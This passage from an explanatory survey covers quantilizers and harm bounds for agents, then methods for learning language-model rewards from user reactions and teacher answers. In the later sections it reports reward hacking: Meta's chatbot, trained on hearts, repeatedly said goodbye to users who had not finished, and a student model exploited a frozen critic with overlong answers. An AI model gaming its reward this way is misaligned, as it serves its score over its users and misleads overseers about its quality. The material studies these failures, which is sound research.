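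The free choice also leaves room for other safety rules. One is to avoid states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. Another is to favor actions that people or other agents usually take in similar situations. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing even these measures of safety. They suggest that the agent choose at random, favoring safer actions, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

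Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, including one that picks at random among options whose expected utility falls in a range. An aspiration-based agent that also follows the additional safety rules can fall outside the theorem, because those rules depend on more than expected utility. Dima and colleagues' experiments concern how efficiently an agent can find its reference policies, so they don't show how well the safety rules prevent harm.

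### Sampling instead of maximizing

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, developed the idea of random choice further in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The post describes a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom. It uses example burritos to learn a distribution b, which gives the probability of each possible burrito. It can make only the burritos in a feasible set F, so it samples from b restricted to F.

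This is dangerous if the only feasible burritos contain harmful microscopic machines, since the machine will then certainly make one of those. Taylor therefore measures how far the restriction departs from ordinary burritos. Its bits of unnaturalness are

k = −log₂ P_b(F),

where P_b(F) is the chance that a burrito drawn from b is feasible. If one natural burrito in eight is feasible, k is 3. For any other way of producing burritos, with distribution f, the measure is

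k = the largest value of log₂(f(x) / b(x)) over all burritos x.

This definition leads to a bound on harm. No burrito is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under f as under b, so f(x) ≤ 2ᵏ · b(x). Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, which may be unknown but can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding over all burritos gives

average cost under f ≤ 2ᵏ · average cost under b.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes how Taylor applies the same idea to actions. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people would usually take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top share q, in proportion to how common each is in the base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so k is at most log₂(1/q).

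| Share of actions sampled | Bits | Largest increase in average cost | Largest chance of a disaster that naturally happens once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 3.3 | 10 times | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 6.6 | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 13.3 | 10,000 times | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.0001% | 19.9 | 1 million times | No limit |

The increase reaches its limit only if all the harmful actions rank near the top. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful. According to MIRI, quantilizing is optimal among strategies that keep harm low in this way.

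Sampling also limits the damage from a faulty classifier. Out of 1,000 frames, the tidy-table classifier from earlier accepted 180 tidy ones and 70 untidy ones. If the robot's ordinary behavior produced outcomes in these proportions, sampling from the accepted quarter would give a tidy table 72% of the time and require 2 bits of selection. A maximizer that found one of the 70 untidy outcomes could produce it every time.

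MIRI also notes that a quantilizer can avoid Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer might be an excellent way to reach a target, but people rarely do it, so it would be rare in the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers only when every option is equally likely in the base distribution, which isn't true of human behavior.

A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing *N* actions from the base distribution and taking the best, as a simpler and almost equally good alternative to quantilizing. No action becomes more than *N* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the average harm is at most *N* times as high.

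### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound requires costs that can't be negative, so it can't offset harm against benefit. Taylor gives the example of butterfly effects, in which making a single burrito changes the course of history. Suppose half of all burritos eventually do a huge amount of good and the other half do an equal amount of harm, so the average effect is zero. Choosing only from the harmful half takes just one bit of unnaturalness. The average cost, counting only harm, doubles, which the bound allows, but the overall effect goes from neutral to disastrous.

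Repeated choices are a problem even without butterfly effects. Suppose a disaster requires seven particular actions in a row, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time. The person has a one in 100 trillion chance of taking all seven. But if each action ranks highest at its step, an agent that samples from the top 1% each time will take all seven. The bits add up, from 6.6 for one choice to about 46.5 for seven, which makes the bound useless.

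Restricting the agent to the top 1% of complete seven-step plans would keep the factor at 100, but someone would have to know the plan's length in advance. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, on the assumption that the harms from different decisions are independent. A disaster that requires all seven steps together would violate that assumption.

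Taylor found a related problem with making many burritos. Each burrito might look natural, but together they could reveal almost everything about the distribution f that produced them, and f itself could contain a dangerous message. Taylor suggested also measuring how unnatural the process that chose f was.

A strict limit on unnaturalness may also prevent useful work. Any new way of making burritos produces some that the old way almost never did, even if all of them are safe. The limit may also rule out tasks at which people seldom succeed. If people succeed once in five tries, sampling only from their successes requires 2.3 bits of unnaturalness. If they succeed once in a million, it requires about 20 bits, which allows harm to rise a millionfold.

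*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes how biased examples can make a dangerous option look more natural than a safe one. Suppose cosmic rays have raised the level of radioactive carbon in all food, and every example burrito comes from that period, but the level is back to normal by the time the machine starts work. None of the burritos it can make is as radioactive as the examples, so they all count as infinitely unnatural.

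The designers might respond by giving the machine more options. One option is a burrito full of tiny machines that filter out ordinary carbon until the radioactivity matches. If bits of tin foil got into some of the examples, the model allows for a little metal too. This option therefore lowers the measured unnaturalness, although the burrito is much stranger.

Taylor replied that burritos with tiny machines in them would still be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed and conceded that a better example might exist, but pointed out that the model ruled out ordinary burritos and did not rule out these. If the model gave the burritos with tiny machines a probability of one in a billion, they would have about 30 bits of unnaturalness. A burrito-making machine with a limit of 10 bits would reject them, but it would also reject ordinary burritos and make nothing.

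### Ten photographs as a base distribution

The tidy table example has a similar bias if the lamp is on in all ten photographs. At noon, closing the curtains and switching on the lamp would make the table look more natural to the robot. That would do little harm, but it means the distribution learned from the photographs isn't the one people had in mind.

Ten examples are also too few to estimate the natural rate of disasters. If none of the ten involved a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, by the usual 95% limit. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% can raise the natural rate up to tenfold, so a limit of 26% would guarantee nothing. To be confident that a quantilizer sampling from the top 1% causes a disaster less than 1% of the time, an engineer would need to know that the natural rate is below 1 in 10,000. That takes about 30,000 examples, all harmless and drawn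 without regard to how they turned out. The marked photographs don't qualify, because the person picked them for being good.

New layouts cause the same problem here as for a conservative concept. A model that contains only the ten photographed tables assigns infinite unnaturalness to every other table, while a broader model may treat some harmful outcomes as natural.

The photographs don't show actions either. A robot that limits itself to natural-looking tables could still produce one in an extraordinary way, such as by locking everyone out while it works. To limit the robot's actions too, the programmer would need a base distribution over them, perhaps from recordings of people laying tables or from the robot's own past attempts. ORIL does something similar when it trains a policy to copy the more promising of its stored actions, but it doesn't provide a bound on harm. In a discussion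 in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

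## Language models trained from approved answers and silence

When a chatbot answers a question, the user may copy the answer, press a like button or do nothing. Copied or liked answers are marked as good, and the far more numerous answers that get no reaction are unlabeled. A company has similar data when it gets one answer per question from a stronger model and has its own model write several more, which nobody judges. In both cases, engineers want to learn a reward from the data and use it to train the language model.

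### Why silence is not disapproval

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for learning from copies, clicks and similar reactions. A satisfied user who only wanted to read an answer won't copy it, so an uncopied answer may still be good. The chance of a reaction also depends on the request. People often copy a good factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they liked it. Most positive-unlabeled (PU) methods ignore this difference because they assume that every good answer is equally likely to get a reaction, an assumption known as "selected completely at random" (SCAR).

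ImplicitRM assumes that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to react. This gives four groups:

| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to react | Copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

A copied answer must belong to the first group, but an uncopied one could belong to any of the other three. Let p be the estimated chance that the user likes the answer and t the estimated chance that the user is inclined to react. The chance that the user liked an uncopied answer is then

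w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

Suppose two answers each have a p of 0.6 and neither was copied. If one answered a factual question and t is 0.8, w is 23%, so the silence is strong evidence against it. If the other came from a casual conversation and t is 0.05, w is 59%, barely below p.

The corrected loss is −log p for a copied answer and

−w · log p − (1 − w) · log(1 − p)

for an uncopied one. A similar loss trains the estimate of t. Both estimates come from small networks that read the internal representation of a frozen language model. In each round, the algorithm calculates w from the current estimates, holds it fixed and updates both networks.

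### When the correction is unbiased

Wang and colleagues prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss computed from users' true opinions if the group probabilities are correct. The proof also assumes that, for a given request and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of whether they are inclined to react, and that users never copy an answer they dislike. An accidental click would violate the last assumption.

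The condition on the group probabilities is hard to meet because ImplicitRM calculates them from the estimates it is trying to learn. The copying rate depends only on the product pt. If users copy 3% of some kind of answer, 60% of users might like it and 5% might be inclined to react, or the reverse. The formulas treat p and t symmetrically, so exchanging the two networks would fit the copies equally well. If both networks started with the same weights, they would stay identical and both estimate √0.03, or about 17%. An engineer would need other information, such as a survey of users who didn't react, to find out which explanation is right.

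### How well ImplicitRM recovers people's ratings

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three collections of rated answers. They counted an answer as liked or disliked depending on which side of the median its rating fell, simulated users' reactions, and compared ImplicitRM with 15 other methods. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Data | Silence counted as bad | Kiryo and colleagues' estimator with the floor | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
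|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

By this measure, counting silence as bad came last of the 16 methods on UltraFeedback, third from last on PKU-SafeRLHF and fifth from last on HelpSteer. ImplicitRM's lead over the best alternative was much smaller, and a method for noisy labels had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on the first two datasets.

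Simulated users always reacted to answers they liked, and the researchers then hid some of these reactions at random. Every good answer therefore had the same chance of a mark, whether it came from a factual question or a casual conversation, so SCAR held. Unlike other PU methods, ImplicitRM is meant to correct for differences in this chance between kinds of request. The results show that it can find unmarked good answers, but the simulation didn't test this correction.

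Wang and colleagues also used the learned rewards to train two language models to be safer. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 92.6% after training with ImplicitRM's reward and 83.8% with the reward learned by treating silence as bad. The judge, another language model, classified any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%. Training lasted only 20 steps, and they did not test whether longer training would teach the models to earn higher rewards without becoming safer.

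### What happened when Meta optimized for hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used real reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, who put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, labeling all messages without one as zero. The reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change Meta measured in how often users gave hearts, across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on this reward.

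They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

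Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Per million messages, raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 produced about 280 more hearts and 21,000 more messages containing "bye". As with the robot reward models, accurate predictions before training did not prevent exploitation.

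It isn't clear that ImplicitRM's correction would help here. The training method compared four answers to the same prompt and kept the best. If only the prompt affected people's inclination to react, it would affect all four answers alike and leave their ranking unchanged. Farewells cause trouble because the answer itself changes how inclined people are to react. We can't tell from the hearts whether people like farewells twice as much or are twice as inclined to react to them. This is the same ambiguity between p and t.

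The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because few people put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

### One teacher answer as the anchor

The approved answers can come from a stronger model instead of from users. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for organizations that run a small model, the student, on their own computers. The method needs one answer per prompt from a stronger model, the teacher, so 10,000 prompts take 10,000 requests. Having the teacher judge eight student answers to each prompt would take 80,000.

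The student first learns to imitate teacher answers. It then improves through the following steps:

1. The teacher answers a prompt. This answer is the anchor and counts as good.
2. The student writes several answers of its own, which are unlabeled because some may be as good as the anchor.
3. The student scores each of its answers, using the anchor as a reference, and also scores the anchor against itself.
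4. The algorithm subtracts the anchor's score from each answer's score, which gives a margin r, and assigns the answer a weight proportional to σ(γr) · exp(r/τ).
5. Training moves the student's probabilities for these answers toward the weights, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained model.

Here σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and γ and τ control how strongly the weights favor high scores. Suppose the anchor scores 1 and three student answers score 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2. With γ at 1 and τ at 1.2, the student answers' weights are 46%, 38% and 16%. The method uses the idea of a positive-unlabeled mixture from PU learning, but not α or the PU risk formula.

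Kou and colleagues prove that the weights rank the answers in the same order as the student's scores, and that the weighted average score is within τ · ln K of the best score among K answers. In their experiments τ was 1.2, so the bound for three answers is 1.3. If scores run from 0 to 1, as in their examples, the bound guarantees nothing, because two scores can't differ by more than 1. Neither result shows that the student's scores are right.

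The table compares the method with imitation alone and with ordinary GRPO using the same anchors and the student's own scores. Each number is the student's win rate against GPT-4o, as judged by a larger model, with ties counted as half a win.

| Task | Student | Imitation alone | GRPO | Kou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.3% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| Geometry | LLaMA3-8B | 45.7% | 45.2% | 63.8% |
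| Creative writing | LLaMA3-8B | 48.2% | 67.3% | 83.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions about images | LLaVA-7B | 13.1% | 9.0% | 14.6% |

The soft weights seem to help, since GRPO had the same anchors and did worse. Some of the writing score reflected length. Correcting for length lowered the student's win rate from 83.4% to 62.3%, although the win rate for imitation alone also fell, to 37.2%.

### When the student's answer is better than the anchor

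Kou and colleagues' formula can in principle reward a student for surpassing the teacher, because an answer that scores higher than the anchor has a positive margin and gets extra weight. But in their example of the scoring step, the anchor scores 1.00 when the student compares it with itself. If 1 is the highest possible score, a better answer can at most tie with the anchor.

It may not even tie, because the student uses the anchor as its reference. If the anchor contains an arithmetic mistake, a student answer that repeats the mistake might score 0.95, while a correct one scores 0.3 because it differs from the anchor. Training would then make the wrong answer more likely. Creative writing has no single right answer, but a student that compares every story with the anchor may still undervalue a good story of a different kind.

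The students beat GPT-4o in many comparisons, so the anchors did not prevent them from writing good answers. Kou and colleagues did not separately examine cases where a student's answer was better than its anchor.

They also did not directly test whether the student learned to exploit its own scoring. They report that the training loss fell steadily, but it could also fall if the student were learning to write answers that it scored too highly. When they varied the penalty for straying from the imitation-trained model, a very strong penalty lowered the win rate on a probability task, while weaker ones gave similar results. This is mild evidence against exploitation over the range they tried.

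### Critics learned from a teacher's answers

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a separate critic to score GPT-5-Chat's answers higher than a student model's answers to the same prompts. The critic's score served as the student's reward, and the critic kept training on the student's latest answers, much as in VICE. The team used about 200,000 prompts and compared the result with training the student to imitate the same GPT-5-Chat answers directly.

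GPT-4o scored the answers on a scale where 50 meant as good as its own. On held-out prompts, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after imitation and 52.1 with the critic, while the teacher scored 51.7. In almost all comparisons by human judges, the critic-trained models won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

Ye and colleagues also trained a critic on answers from an imitation-trained student, froze the critic, and then trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the critic with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words). When the critic kept learning, they saw no such collapse throughout a run of about 2,400 steps.

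That doesn't rule out milder exploitation. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher's and 322 for its own before training. The researchers also used GPT-4o scores to choose which version of each model to report, considering only versions with answers of acceptable length.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what such a critic rewards. For a given prompt, the ideal score is

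log(teacher's probability of the answer / student's probability of the answer) + a constant.

This formula scores an answer by how much more often the teacher gives it than the student does. Suppose the student gives an excellent answer 10% of the time and the teacher gives it 1% of the time. Without the constant, its score is log 0.1, or −2.3. An ordinary answer that the teacher gives 60% of the time and the student 50% scores log 1.2, or 0.18. Training therefore makes the student give the excellent answer less often.

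Ma and colleagues also changed the critic's training so that half of its comparisons used answers from recent earlier versions of the student. This kept the critic able to detect faults that had temporarily disappeared from the student's answers. The change raised average scores by 1 to 2 percentage points for two students and three judges, with the same amount of critic training. In one run, the critic rated most of the student's answers above the teacher's only once, down from six times without the change. The researchers did not test whether the student would exploit this critic under longer or stronger optimization.

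In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used one language model as both student and critic. The critic sees an expert's answer and the student's answer, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. It earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and less for a tie. If a tie earns 0.6, the critic does best to declare one whenever it is less than 60% sure which answer is the expert's. The tie option gives the student a steadier reward once its answers are about as good as the expert's. But if the student's answer is recognizably better, the critic still earns more by picking the expert's, which leaves the student with no reward.

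One test of the method used Countdown, a task of combining four numbers to make 24, where a program can check every answer. The program scored the student's answers but was not used in training, so a student that had only learned to fool the critic would not have solved more problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 13.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative that also trained without a checker, and nearly as well as one trained with it. In poetry writing, where no such check exists, a larger model's win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher than the best alternative's.

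Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels instead. They argue that a critic learns to recognize style if all expert text is labeled good and all of the model's text is labeled bad. They therefore labeled the model's solution good if its final answer matched the expert's, and added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. This works only for questions whose final answers are easy to compare, and lucky guesses are also labeled good.

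Their learned reward beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, when they picked the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. Results depended heavily on the version. Qwen2.5-7B solved 70.1% of grade-school math problems after imitation and 85.8% with a single score for each whole solution, but only 38.4% when the critic scored every token.
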